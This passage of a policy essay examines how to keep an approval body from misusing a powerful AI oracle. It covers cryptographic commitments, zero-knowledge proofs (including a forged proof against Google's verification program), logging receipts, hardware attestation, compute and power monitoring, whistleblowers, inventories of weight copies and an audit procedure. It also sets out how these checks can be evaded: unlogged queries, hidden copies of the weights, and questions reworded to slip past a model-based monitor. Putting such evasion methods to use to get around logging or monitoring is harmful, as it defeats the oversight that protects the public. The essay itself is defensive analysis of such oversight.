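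AUDIT also fits an oracle poorly for a more basic reason, which is that Frankle and colleagues allow for agencies that cheat but assume that the courts follow the protocol. An oracle's approval body does the judge's job, and it is also a party that might cheat. It could prove that its technicians asked the oracle the question its members approved, which would expose a technician who had altered the wording. But the proof would also succeed if the members had approved a question for their own benefit.

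### Rules that are secret too

AUDIT checks requests against a judge's order. In *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws*, Goldwasser and Park (2017) considered a harder case, in which the government keeps both its records and the rules governing them secret. In their scheme, an agency proves that its hidden records obey a hidden rule. It can't back-date a record, and it has to account for any it deletes. A variant also makes the agency pay a fee that depends on a record's contents, for example when the record breaks a regulation, while keeping those contents private.

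An approval body might have an honest reason to keep its list of sealable subjects secret, because attackers could learn from a detailed list which methods worry the experts. The body could publish a cryptographic commitment to the list and prove that each sealed entry falls under one of its items, without revealing the list. It couldn't then add an item to cover a private query it had already sealed.

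But a secret rule could be "seal whatever the chair wants sealed", and the body could then produce valid proofs for all five of its members' private queries. Somebody outside the body therefore has to read the full rule before anyone relies on the proofs, and the body should publish at least a general version of it.

### Google's hidden circuits

In March 2026 a team led by Google used a zero-knowledge proof to announce a dangerous finding without publishing it. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) note in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that earlier work had mostly tried this approach on flaws that were already public. Although the finding came from human researchers rather than an AI system, they faced the same problem as an oracle's keepers.

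Elliptic curve cryptography protects Bitcoin, Ethereum, much web traffic and many electronic passports. A large enough quantum computer could break it, though nobody has built one. How large and fast the machine must be depends largely on the number of logical qubits, which are its error-corrected working memory, and the number of Toffoli gates, the operations that account for most of the running time. Craig Gidney, one of the team, had found a much more efficient way for such a machine to add two points on a curve, the step that requires most of the attack's computation. Using his method, the team estimated that a full attack would need at most 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. The lowest gate count previously published was about 200 million, with more than twice as many qubits. A suitable machine could break a key in about nine minutes.

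Babbush and colleagues feared that attackers could use the circuits (the exact sequences of operations), and that owners of vulnerable systems would need far longer to repair them than the few months a software embargo usually lasts. They didn't want to stay silent either, because people who overestimate the resources an attack needs may delay their defences. They also thought that an unsupported claim could damage public confidence in cryptocurrencies, which gives the coins part of their value. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) add that Google consulted the US government, and urge other teams to follow the same practice.

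The team published hashes of two secret circuits and proved that each one adds points correctly within stated limits. One used at most 1,175 qubits and 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other 1,425 qubits and 2.1 million gates. A full attack runs the addition 28 times, with some table lookups each time, so for the circuit with fewer qubits the total is

28 × (2,700,000 + 3 × 2^16) = about 81 million gates,

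which is within the 90 million that the team announced.

The proof covers a program that ran each circuit on 9,024 test inputs and found no errors. The program derived the inputs from the circuit, so the team couldn't pick easy ones. A circuit wrong on more than 1 percent of inputs would have at most a 0.99^9024 chance of passing, or about 2^−130. A few errors don't matter, because the attack still works if a small share of the additions fail.

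### A forged proof

Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits soon produced a false proof that looked better than Google's. It passed Google's own verification software, but the circuit it appeared to show, with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, does not exist. Trail of Bits explains that Ryan had found two mistakes in the program that ran the tests.

The program didn't check that every operation in a circuit was one of the 18 permitted types. Ryan put in invalid codes that made it carry out a Toffoli gate but skip the line that counted it. His circuit actually used nearly six million Toffoli gates. The program also didn't check that an operation's inputs and output were different qubits. Ryan could reset a qubit to zero by using it for all of them. A quantum computer can't do that with these operations because each has to be reversible. He could then build the addition from ordinary computer logic.

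Google repaired the program and issued new proofs, and Babbush and colleagues posted the corrected version in mid-April. Their estimates didn't change. But nobody could have told the forgery from a genuine proof by looking at it. Ryan found the mistakes only because Google had published its software with good instructions. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers.

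A dishonest approval body that commissioned its own checking program could have someone plant a mistake in it, and then produce a proof of six approvals for a query that had two. Outsiders should therefore write the program and publish it for people like Ryan to attack before the first query. The body would also have to keep the hidden data so that it could issue new proofs if somebody found a mistake later. Google could issue new proofs because it still had its circuits, but a body that had lost, or claimed to have lost, the random value behind a commitment couldn't, and every proof it had made with the faulty program would be in doubt.

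### How the secret came out

On 1 June, two months after Google's announcement, a French researcher published circuits of similar cost. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, used slightly more qubits than Google and somewhat fewer gates. He released his code as well, following the field's usual practice of making such results fully reproducible. (Bischoff, in *Why mathematicians are suddenly hiding research results*, gives the secret only a few days, but the dates of the papers show two months.)

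Gidney (2026), in *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, admits that his team hadn't expected the secret to last the year. Circuits for different purposes share parts such as adders and multipliers. Four months before the announcement, the team had published a paper on another algorithm that included a way to multiply with fewer qubits. Schrottenloher read the team's earlier papers and combined their ideas. An approval body could make the same mistake by sealing one answer and publishing another that used the same trick.

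The company Eigen Labs soon used Google's public verification software to run an open contest with more than 100 participants. In about two months, they improved on Google's result, reaching 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, according to The Block's *Researchers halve quantum resource benchmark for key operation in Bitcoin, Ethereum attack* (2026). The contestants caution that they and Google counted resources somewhat differently.

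| Circuit for one point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates |
|---|---|---|
| Google, fewer qubits (March) | 1,175 | 2.7 million |
| Google, fewer gates (March) | 1,425 | 2.1 million |
| Forgery by Trail of Bits (April) | 1,164 | 0 reported, 6.0 million used |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits (June) | 1,192 | about 2.4 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates (June) | 1,446 | about 1.9 million |
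| Open contest (reported in September) | 1,151 | 1.3 million |

Google had withheld the circuits but given everyone a tool for scoring their own attempts. AI systems can use such tools too. In *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026), language models proposed circuits, and a separate program checked and scored them. The models found a new design for modular inversion, the most resource-intensive step in earlier published circuits for adding points. If a body publishes an automatic test that its secret answer passes, other people's AI systems can search for an answer that passes it.

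### Gidney's reasons, applied to an oracle

Gidney enjoyed the experiment but decided that his field should go back to open publication. He gives three reasons, and they don't all apply equally to an oracle's log.

He argues that announcing a secret attracts people to it. Quantum computing is a small field, and he thinks wide attention could bring a hundred times as many people to one of its problems. The contest was a direct result of his team's paper. For an oracle, the risk of attracting people depends on what the body proves about a sealed entry. A proof that "this sealed entry contains a way to defeat existing vaccines" would attract people who want to misuse it. If every sealed entry carries the same proof of six approvals, the proofs don't draw attention to any particular entry.

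Knowing that a solution exists can also help someone find it. Gidney's example is George Dantzig, who solved two open problems in statistics because he thought they were homework. A proof about an answer's content gives this help, but a proof about the vote adds none, since the commitment already revealed that an entry exists.

The last reason is coercion. A zero-knowledge proof hides the solution but reveals who has it, so criminals and governments know whom to threaten. Gidney thinks it would be foolish to publish one if large quantum computers already existed and only the people publishing it knew the attack. This reason applies more strongly to an oracle than to Google, because an attacker could use a pathogen answer today. Hiding which six members voted yes offers little protection when everyone knows the names of all nine. It would be safer if most members didn't keep a readable copy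 of the answer after the vote.

His conclusion fits the circuits well. In the earlier formula for the harm of publication, H = m × D × T, the time T until others found the answer was two months, and the chance m of misuse in that time was close to zero because the necessary machine doesn't exist. According to Xakep's *Google* (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green had also thought in the spring that the fears were exaggerated and the secrecy was closer to a publicity stunt. With so little harm to prevent, the drawbacks of secrecy outweigh its benefit, and one of them is that other scientists can't build on a hidden method. The Google case gives no reason to publish the hypothetical pathogen answer, which had a T of ten years and a damage figure in the trillions.

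However, the case is a good reason not to let a proof replace eventual disclosure. Trail of Bits makes this point about software flaws, where defenders need the technical details sooner or later. Even a sealed entry with a perfect set of proofs needs a date for opening it, or at least for reconsidering the seal.

### What nobody can write as a program

A zero-knowledge proof needs a statement precise enough for a computer to check. "Approved by six members" qualifies, because checking it takes only arithmetic on nine public numbers. So do "every recipient is on the approved list" and "the body wrote its reasons before it received the answer", if the ledger's times are reliable. A proof can't establish that a query was "not self-serving", because that depends on why its approvers wanted the answer and what they did with it, and most of that isn't in the entry.

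Nine members approved the secretariat's query about which arguments would sway each legislator before the vote on the body's renewal. All the recipients were authorized, and none of them owned shares in anything relevant. The body could prove all of these facts. The proof of the vote would show that at least six members approved the query, but nobody could tell without reading the question that those members had taken part in an abuse.

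The body can narrow the gap by proving more facts that tend to go with honesty, such as those established by checking the register of shareholdings. Each proof removes an easy way to cheat. But members will know exactly what the program checks, and a member whose brother is on the register can send the answer to a friend who isn't.

A more ambitious idea is to have an AI model read the sealed entry and judge whether it looks self-serving, then prove in zero knowledge that a specific model gave that verdict. Proving every step of a large model's calculation would take a great deal of computation. The proof also wouldn't show that the verdict was right, and members with their own copy of the model could reword a question until it passed. A hidden set of test entries, some of them abusive, would let outsiders estimate how often the model missed abuse, but only for the kinds of abuse somebody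 had thought to include.

Neither a commitment nor a proof can correct an entry that was false from the start. A member who has obtained the secret numbers of five colleagues can approve anything alone. Even a body that could prove everything about its log might be asking other questions elsewhere.

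## Making sure every query reaches the log

AUDIT, the system for secret surveillance orders, has the same gap. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can make a log match what happened "using technological means alone", and most of their analysis assumes that people record events correctly.

Frankle and colleagues have a partial remedy, because every data request involves two parties. If an agency asks a company for data without posting a commitment, the company can see the omission and has a reason to tell the judge, since it might otherwise look careless or complicit. But if the agency and the company collude, both can post nothing, and nobody watching the ledger will notice. Frankle and colleagues leave that case to the courts, where a judge should check the ledger when the data turns up as evidence. That doesn't help when the data is never used in court. Tara Lenich, the Brooklyn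 prosecutor, presumably never meant to use her wiretaps as evidence, and a member of the approval body who asks about a patent case in order to buy shares won't show a judge the answer.

### What an off-log query is worth

An off-log query is a question put to the oracle, or to a copy of it, that never enters the log. Delays, redactions, audits and commitments all apply to log entries, so they don't cover a query that was never logged. A dishonest body that can ask questions off the log can accept any publication rule its critics want and still hide those questions. Making the log complete therefore matters more than any choice about what to publish.

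The table shows a member's expected loss when 99 percent of self-serving queries reach the log and when only 60 percent do. It uses the earlier figures: a $1 million gain for the member, a $5 million loss if caught, a 60 percent chance of recognition, and a 90 percent chance of timely disclosure after prompt publication.

| Who can read the entry | Expected loss, 99% logged | Expected loss, 60% logged |
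|---|---|---|
| The public, promptly | $2,673,000 | $1,620,000 |
| Auditors who read all 40 sealed entries | $2,970,000 | $1,800,000 |
| Auditors who read 20 of the 40 | $1,485,000 | $900,000 |

Prompt publication deters the member even if the log misses two in five self-serving queries. Gaps matter more when the body also seals some entries. If the auditors read half the sealed entries, the log deters the member only if it captures more than two thirds of self-serving queries. Gaps also shorten the longest publication delay that still deters the member. If the member's loss halves every two years, as assumed earlier, that delay is 2.8 years when the log captures 99 percent of self-serving queries and 1.4 years when it captures 60 percent.

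These figures assume that the member can't tell which queries will go unrecorded. But a logging rate of 60 percent would probably mean that some ways of reaching the oracle are logged and others aren't. A member who knows an unlogged way has an expected loss of zero, however diligent the auditors are. The same is true at 99 percent if one person makes all the unlogged queries. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) similarly expect that a state breaking an AI treaty would choose to evade whichever check was least likely to catch it.

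### No answer without a receipt

The web already has a rule that makes logging hard to skip. Certificate Transparency is a system of public logs for websites' identity certificates. When a log operator accepts a certificate, it returns a signed receipt promising to list it. According to Google's *Certificate Transparency*, Chrome requires all certificates issued after 30 April 2018 to be disclosed in these logs. Without proof of disclosure, Chrome blocks the connection and shows a full-page warning.

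Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires receipts from two logs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and from three logs for a longer-lived one. The receipts must come from at least two log operators. Issuing a certificate without receipts doesn't break Chrome's rules, but the certificate won't work. According to SSLMate, a company that monitors certificates, certificate authorities issued more than 150,000 certificates with invalid receipts in March 2023, and Chrome and Apple's Safari rejected them.

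An oracle's software could keep each answer encrypted until two ledger operators outside the approval body had issued receipts. A safer design would require receipts for the question before the oracle starts and for the answer before anyone reads it. If somebody then cancelled a run halfway, the question would still be on the ledger.

However, an answer about a patent case is just as useful if it was never logged, unlike a certificate, which browsers reject unless it is logged. Ministries and courts could refuse to act on answers without receipts. That would prevent officials from relying on them openly, but the member's cousin could still use one to buy shares. The check that a query has been logged therefore has to happen before the answer leaves the machine, and the body must not be able to switch it off.

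Chrome also makes exceptions that an oracle shouldn't copy. Administrators can set policies that exempt some certificates, and the rule doesn't cover certificates from an agency's own internal authority, as the US government page *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* explains. Chrome also stops enforcing the rule if it hasn't received an updated list of logs for 70 days. This makes sense for a browser, which might otherwise cut people off from much of the web. An oracle that loses contact with its ledger should stop answering, even though an urgent question might then have to wait for a repair. Its test and maintenance questions should need receipts too, because otherwise someone could pass off a private question as a test.

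A receipt only promises that a query will be added to the ledger. Hardenize's *Chrome removes one Google log requirement from CT policy* points out that several log operators could collude to hide a certificate that carries all the right receipts. Browser makers therefore check later whether certificates seen in public are in the logs. Anyone who holds a receipt for an oracle query should likewise ask, some weeks later, for proof that the ledger contains the query.

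### Machines that prove what they are running

Whoever controls the computer could replace the software that the receipt rule depends on. Attestation defends against this by having a security chip inside the computer sign a statement of exactly which software is running, using a key that never leaves the chip.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a working system for requests that are too demanding for an iPhone's own AI models. It works roughly as follows:

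1. Apple publishes a hash of every software release in an append-only log, and later the software itself, so that researchers can inspect it.
2. Each server's security hardware lets only approved software run.
3. The server sends the phone a signed statement of the software's hash.
4. The phone encrypts its request for that server only if the hash is in the public log.

Apple logs the software its servers run but deliberately keeps no record of the requests. The servers delete each request after answering it, and they have no general-purpose logging tool or remote access for staff. An oracle would instead need software that can't produce an answer without creating a log entry. Apple's method could still show outsiders that the oracle's computer was running that software.

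In Apple's system, the phone enforces the rule by withholding the request. A dishonest member's device wouldn't do this, so someone else has to withhold something the oracle needs. The best candidate is the model's weights, the large file of numbers that training produces and the model needs to run. The body could encrypt the weights, and independent trustees could release the key only to a machine that attests to running the logging software.

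Who approves new software matters as much as the attestation. Apple keeps that power for itself, which is reasonable when the main purpose is to protect its customers. An approval body with that power could approve a version that didn't log queries. Baker and colleagues suggest that a chosen verifier could replace the manufacturer in approving a chip's basic software.

Someone with physical access might also attack the hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of each server's components, seals the server with a tamper switch and checks it again at the data centre, while an outside observer monitors the process. In June 2026, it began extending the system to Google's data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the Google hardware involved and, for the most sensitive components, attestations from security hardware made by two independent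 manufacturers. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections that summer.

Outsiders still have to trust people to some extent. Apple (2026) had Ernst & Young examine its controls over how it sets up these servers. An approval body might own the building where its oracle runs, which would give it more opportunity to tamper than most attackers have. Baker and colleagues expect that skilled attackers could defeat current versions of these chip features, and they call for better designs and random inspections.

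### Comparing the log with the computing time

Outsiders can also look for missing entries by measuring how much computing the machines have done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls this compute accounting. A verifier adds up the operator's declared and verified computing and compares the total with what the chips could have done. If too little is left over for a forbidden project, the operator probably didn't run one. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that issues a receipt for each job, so that verifiers can add up the receipts.

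To convert a logged query into machine time, a verifier would calculate

hours = operations needed ÷ (the chip's top speed per hour × utilization),

where utilization is the share of the top speed that the chip actually reaches. Baker and colleagues report that it can vary from under 1 percent to about 90 percent, depending on the task, the hardware and the programming. Chips also repeat some calculations to save memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a training run declared as 10^25 operations that really took 1.5 × 10^25.

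These methods are meant for projects that use thousands of chips for months, and an approval body's private queries would be tiny in comparison. Suppose the oracle runs 1,000 queries a year at two hours each, and the members keep their five private queries off the log. The machines run for 2,000 hours, and the log accounts for 1,990. If the verifier's estimate of utilization is off by 10%, the error is about 200 hours, which could hide 100 queries. To detect five, the verifier would need an error below 0.5%.

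Comparing times could work better than comparing totals. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe onto the power supply of a single AI chip and trained a monitor to recognize the chip's permitted work from the current. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of AI training hidden among ordinary question-answering, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. When Kimpson left idling out of the permitted work, the monitor raised the alarm for 99.97 percent of the idle time, so the current is evidently very different when a chip is answering and when it is idle. An oracle's auditors could use such a probe to find when the machine was busy, then look for a log entry for each busy period.

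Kimpson tested the monitor on one chip running a very small model, and the test was for hidden training rather than an unlogged question among logged ones. The monitor also depends on normal work being recorded honestly, so outsiders would have to supervise the recording. They could then test the monitor by running a few unlogged questions and checking that it detected them.

Any such comparison also assumes that each log entry describes the work correctly. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to rerun a model's logged answers and measure whether the claimed model is likely to have produced them. Auditors could use this on a sample of entries to catch a doctored answer, but it can't show that an entry is missing. Cost is not a good reason to keep an incomplete log, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storing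 the data adds about 0.01 percent or less to the cost of running a large model.

### Receipts for people who ask

People who submit questions can also check the log if each of them gets a signed, numbered receipt before the body makes its decision. They can later look up the number on the ledger, and if it is missing, the receipt is evidence against the body. Baker and colleagues similarly suggest that AI companies' customers could keep their own records and hand them over when a verifier asks.

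People whose questions are refused need receipts most. AUDIT requires agencies to post commitments only for successful requests, though Frankle and colleagues note that courts could easily add commitments for other requests. An oracle's log with the same rule would omit the refusal of the opposition party's question about the government's budget. The ledger's operators should issue the receipts, because a body that wanted to hide a refusal could do so by not sending a receipt.

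Askers' receipts do little to reveal when members' own queries are left out of the log, because neither a member nor a member's cousin will complain about the omission. Another party has to see those queries. The company that runs the data centre could keep its own record of every run, and auditors could compare it with the body's log. The body and the company would then have to collude to hide a query, as the agency and the company would under AUDIT.

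### Staff who can report safely

The people who operate the machines may know about a query that no instrument has recorded. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but doubt how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices a violation needs and how loyal they are. To protect people who report, they suggest that every employee meet the verifier for the same length of time, so that the length of a meeting doesn't reveal who reported. The employer and the verifier could agree in advance what staff may disclose. For an oracle, staff could be allowed to report that an unlogged query took place, but not to repeat a dangerous answer. A reward might encourage false accusations, so Baker and colleagues would pay it only when independent evidence confirms the report.

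The number of people who know is important. If each of n people has a 10 percent chance of reporting, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.9^n.

A secret training project might easily involve 20 people, in which case the chance is 88 percent. Two people could be enough for a single question, and the chance is then 19 percent. The body could raise this figure by requiring staff from several institutions to be present whenever the oracle runs.

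### The second copy

These checks cover only the official oracle. Someone with another copy of the weights and the chips to run it can query that copy without getting receipts from the ledger. The checks will still pass, because the official machine will truthfully attest to its software, its computing time will match its log, and honest askers will find all their queries on the ledger.

Copies of a model are hard to find because its weights are only a file. Rinberg and colleagues assume that someone could smuggle a one-terabyte model out of a data centre in about a day by hiding it in ordinary traffic, though their detection method would lengthen this to more than 200 days. Baker and colleagues point out that AI chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because chips take up much more space. But the hidden data centres they want to detect hold thousands of chips, and answering one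 question takes far fewer.

The body therefore needs an inventory of every copy, including backups and the versions saved during training. The inventory should start before training ends, because copies made before it starts might never be listed. Each copy should stay encrypted, and trustees should release the key only to machines on a public list like Apple's ledger of Google hardware. The ledger should record each release. Outsiders could then check the listed copies, but no inventory can prove that there are no unlisted ones. The inventory also wouldn't cover another developer's model of similar ability, which a member could use instead of the oracle.

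Staff reports are the only one of the five defences that still works against an unlisted copy. If two people know about the copy, each with a 10 percent chance of reporting it, and every report leads to the full penalty, the member's expected loss is 19 percent of $5 million, or $950,000, slightly less than the $1 million gain. If three people have to know, the expected loss rises to $1,355,000, which is enough to deter. Encrypting the weights so that using them takes several people would therefore make a secret copy harder to run and more likely to be reported.

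## The four compromises combined in one procedure

Even if every query reaches the log, the approval body has to decide how much of each entry the public may read, and when. Delay, redaction, auditors and commitments fail in different ways, so a law could combine them and let each make up for some of the others' weaknesses. The procedure below illustrates one way to do this for the nine-member body. Nobody has tried it.

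### The procedure

1. The asker submits a question and gets a numbered receipt from the outside organizations that run the ledger. The members vote and write down their reasons.
2. The body posts a commitment to the question, the asker's name, the votes and the reasons. The oracle can't start without it.
3. The oracle answers. Before anyone can read the answer, its software posts a second commitment, which covers the answer and the approved recipients. An encrypted copy of the entry goes to a custodian, and trustees hold shares of the key.
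4. Within two days, the body either publishes the whole entry or seals it. To seal it, the body must cite an item on a published list of hazards, give a reason and set an opening date.
5. Within 14 days, three cleared auditors, appointed by rival institutions, read every sealed entry. Any one of the three can ask a court to open an entry.
6. Within 21 days, the body publishes a redacted version that the auditors have approved.
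7. On the opening date, the trustees release the full text unless the court has renewed the seal. The body may ask for a renewal but has no vote on it.

The conditions in the fourth step resemble the American rules for classified documents. *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires officials who classify something to identify themselves, give a concise reason and set a date or event for declassification. They may not use secrecy to hide lawbreaking or prevent embarrassment. The order also encourages people with lawful access to a secret to challenge its classification, and provides for impartial review and protection from retribution. An oracle's staff and recipients should have the same right. The order also bars officials from classifying information if they significantly doubt the need, but it creates no right to enforce this rule in court, which the oracle's auditors would need.

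*Deep Secrecy* (Pozen, 2010) compares government secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is deep if a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something. It is shallow if the public knows that officials are withholding a particular item. Pozen finds deep secrets much harder to justify, partly because nobody can demand a document without suspecting that it exists. If a commitment is posted before the oracle starts, any logged query that is withheld is only a shallow secret.

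### Four invented queries

Suppose a hospital asks on 2 March which of two common painkillers causes fewer falls among patients over eighty. For two days only the body and the hospital know the question and the answer, while the public can see that a query took place. On 4 March the body publishes everything, so the auditors have nothing to read, and anyone can check the text against the commitments. A suspicious reader can also check the list of recipients to see whether a painkiller manufacturer got the answer early.

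On the same day, a bank asks the oracle to check some widely used payment software, and the oracle finds a serious flaw. The body sends the answer to the manufacturer at once and seals the entry for three months. By 16 March the auditors have read the entry and confirmed that the manufacturer received the answer. A week later the public learns that a bank asked about software, but not which product. The full text comes out in June, unless the court grants more time for repairs.

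The court could receive many such requests. By 2 November 2026, open-source maintainers had acknowledged about seven in ten of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them but had patched only about one in eight. Both shares will probably rise, because some of the reports were only days old. Even after a patch is released, people who haven't installed it remain vulnerable.

Other companies will also want early warning. According to Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, its flaw-finding model, to roughly 50 organizations, including Microsoft and Apple. The law should fix such a list in advance, because an approval body that drew it up after seeing an answer could add a friend's company. A government office could also pass on warnings. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) describes an American plan for a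 clearinghouse that would validate software flaws and coordinate the distribution of patches, run by the Treasury in consultation with the National Security Agency, among others. An intelligence agency may prefer to keep a flaw for hacking, so the auditors should still check that the manufacturer was told directly.

The auditors would also need software experts, because neither a seal nor a hash shows how serious a flaw is. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* objected that Anthropic's claim of thousands of severe flaws relied on only 198 manual reviews. Anthropic says outside firms it engaged have since reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 percent of them as valid. That largely resolves the doubt about whether the flaws are real, but valid flaws can still be minor.

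The veterinary laboratory's question is harder. The laboratory asked which mutations would let a livestock virus spread among people. Suppose the answer will stay dangerous for forty years. The members and two of the laboratory's virologists know the answer, and the auditors know it by 16 March. On 23 March the public learns only that a laboratory asked about virology and that the auditors agreed with the seal. The opening date is ten years away, and the court will probably renew the seal three times. If the laboratory's director privately sold the answer, the public would have to rely on the auditors to discover the sale.

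In the last query, on 2 March, the body's own secretariat asks which arguments would sway each legislator before the 20 April vote on renewing the body. The members approve the query, receive the answer and seal the entry for two years as a risk of "large-scale manipulation". The public sees one more commitment that looks like the others. By 16 March each auditor has read the question, the legislators' names and the list of recipients. If an auditor objects and the court takes two weeks to open the entry, the legislators can read it on 30 March, three weeks before they vote.

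Using the earlier invented figures, each auditor has a 20 percent chance of being under the body's control, and an honest auditor recognizes self-dealing 60 percent of the time. Each therefore has a 48 percent chance of raising the alarm, and the chance that at least one of the three does is

1 − 0.52³ = 0.86.

With a 95 percent chance that the query reached the log, the overall chance of detection is 82 percent. A member who would lose $5 million if caught has an expected loss of about $4.1 million, well above the $1 million gain. This assumes that the auditors miss things independently, which is optimistic if the secretariat gives them all the same briefing.

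If all three miss it, a reporter may still notice from the redacted entry of 23 March that the secretariat asked about persuasion shortly before the renewal vote and that all nine members received the answer. Otherwise the public finds out two years later, when the legislators have already voted and, under the earlier assumption, the members' potential loss has halved.

The procedure would not catch a faster abuse in time. If the vote were on 9 March, the auditors might not read the entry until a week later. Questions from the body's members and staff, or about the people who oversee them, should therefore go to the auditors before anyone receives the answer. A careful member would get around this by having a cousin submit a vaguely worded question, and no step in the procedure would detect the secretariat using a private copy of the oracle.

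### The compromises compared

| Compromise | Self-dealing it exposes | What it leaks | Whom the public has to trust | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed disclosure | Anything visible in the full entry, but only after the opening date | The whole answer, which may still be dangerous | Whoever can renew the seal | Renewals become routine, or the members have left office or taken power |
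| Redacted logs | Favoured recipients, some unequal refusals, suspicious timing | The likely subject, and clues that readers can combine | Whoever makes or approves the cuts | The cuts remove the evidence of abuse |
| Cleared auditors | Improper questions and false claims of hazard, within days | Whatever an auditor reveals | The auditors and the institutions that appoint them | The body captures or misleads them, or somebody dismisses them |
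| Cryptographic commitments | Later changes to an entry, and refusals to open it | The timing and number of queries | The witnesses who keep old copies of the ledger | The entry was false from the start, or nobody can open it |

Of the four, only the auditors are likely to expose the secretariat's question before the vote, so the procedure depends heavily on them. The commitments protect the auditors from doctored entries, and the redacted versions let outsiders see some of what the auditors might have missed. After the opening date, the public can judge the auditors as well as the body by comparing an auditor's approval of a seal with what the entry contained.

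### Where the parts conflict

Posting a commitment before each query reveals when people use the oracle and how often. The body in the running example handles about three queries a day. If it posted thirty commitments the morning after a bank failed, traders would conclude that officials were worried. On Anthropic's ledger, anyone can see at least nine findings dated 31 October 2026 that both Claude and an outside firm rated high-severity, though the dates come from Anthropic's own records.

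Frankle and colleagues recognized this problem in their design for secret surveillance orders. In an area with little crime, a criminal gang might change its behaviour just because it saw that a particular local judge had approved some surveillance. They suggest letting a higher court post the commitment, or using a kind of signature that shows only that some judge in a group signed it. Either method hides which judge acted but not how many orders there were. An oracle's body could hide the number by adding dummies until each day's total reached thirty. The auditors would then have to open almost 10,000 dummies a year to look for disguised queries, though software could check most of them.

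Even with dummies, the approval body couldn't deny having a log entry that somebody already knew about. American agencies sometimes give a Glomar response, refusing to confirm or deny that a document exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on publicity defends this as a general policy, provided that the public can debate the permitted grounds for it and there are procedural checks. The approval body could adopt a narrower version by publishing "subject withheld" in place of a category. It would have to use the phrase for some harmless entries too, or the phrase would reveal which entries were the most dangerous.

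The automatic opening date is a problem for answers that stay dangerous for decades. The American order limits most secrets to 25 years at first and forbids classifying anything indefinitely. But it lets the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction stay secret for up to 75 years, according to the National Archives' *Exemptions from Automatic Declassification*. The laboratory's virus answer would need a similar exception.

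Exceptions can become common even when a separate panel has to approve them. An American agency may ask to keep information secret beyond 50 years only in "extraordinary cases". Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *New Exemptions from 50 Year Declassification Approved* reports that dozens of agencies obtained permission, including all the major national security agencies. The United States Mint obtained an exemption for information 75 years old, though it covered only the security specifications of the gold depository at Fort Knox. John Fitzpatrick, who directed the office that oversees classification, replied that the panel had refused blanket exemptions and made some agencies narrow their requests.

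His answer is reasonable, but he declined to describe the panel's deliberations in detail because it is a presidential body, so outsiders couldn't judge how strict it had been. A court that renews an oracle's seals should belong to a different branch of government from the body and should publish how many renewals it grants, narrows and refuses.

If the court forgot to rule, the trustees would publish the virus answer by default. For a short list of lasting hazards, the law could instead require the trustees to wait, and bar the oracle from taking new questions until the court rules. The body would then have a strong reason to remind the court, and a dishonest body couldn't keep an entry secret because the court neglected to rule. But a hospital with an urgent question might have to wait until the court ruled on the virus answer.

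More auditors also mean more possible leaks. In *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016), a physicist modelled how long large conspiracies could stay secret. If N people know a secret and each has a chance p of exposing it per unit of time, the chance that it comes out within a time t is

L = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N)).

Grimes estimated p from known scandals. In *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021), he used a value equivalent to about four in a million per person per year, which he deliberately chose to favour conspirators. Nobody has measured the rate for auditors. The table compares his rate with the 1 percent a year assumed earlier, counting only members and auditors.

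| People who can read the virus answer | Leak within ten years, at 1% a year each | Leak within ten years, at Grimes's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nine members | 58% | 0.04% |
| Nine members and three auditors | 68% | 0.05% |
| Three members and three auditors | 44% | 0.02% |

The two rates give very different results, but at either rate the body can more than offset the addition of auditors by letting fewer of its own members read the answer. For example, all nine members can vote on whether to ask about a virus, and only three of them can read the answer.

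### Questions the body should refuse to ask

The procedure assumes that at least one outsider can read every entry. A law could make this a requirement by forbidding the body to ask any question whose answer it could never disclose to an outsider. Outsiders would include auditors and vaccine makers under a duty of secrecy, so the law would allow the question about the livestock virus. It would forbid a question whose answer the members meant to keep to themselves.

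The main argument for the rule is accountability. The Blog of the APA (2026) points out that people can't hold officials to account without knowing what they are doing and why. Governments that claim emergency powers of secrecy must also be able to cite principles that permit the secrecy. The members could cite such a principle for a query that nobody else would ever read, but no outsider could check that it applied.

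Kant's publicity test also gives some support, though its result depends on how generally one states the rule. The members could probably announce "We keep some answers secret for public safety" and still follow that rule, but they could not do the same with "We ask for weapons that only we will ever know about," because the public would shut the oracle down. Without an outside reader, nobody could tell which rule the members were following.

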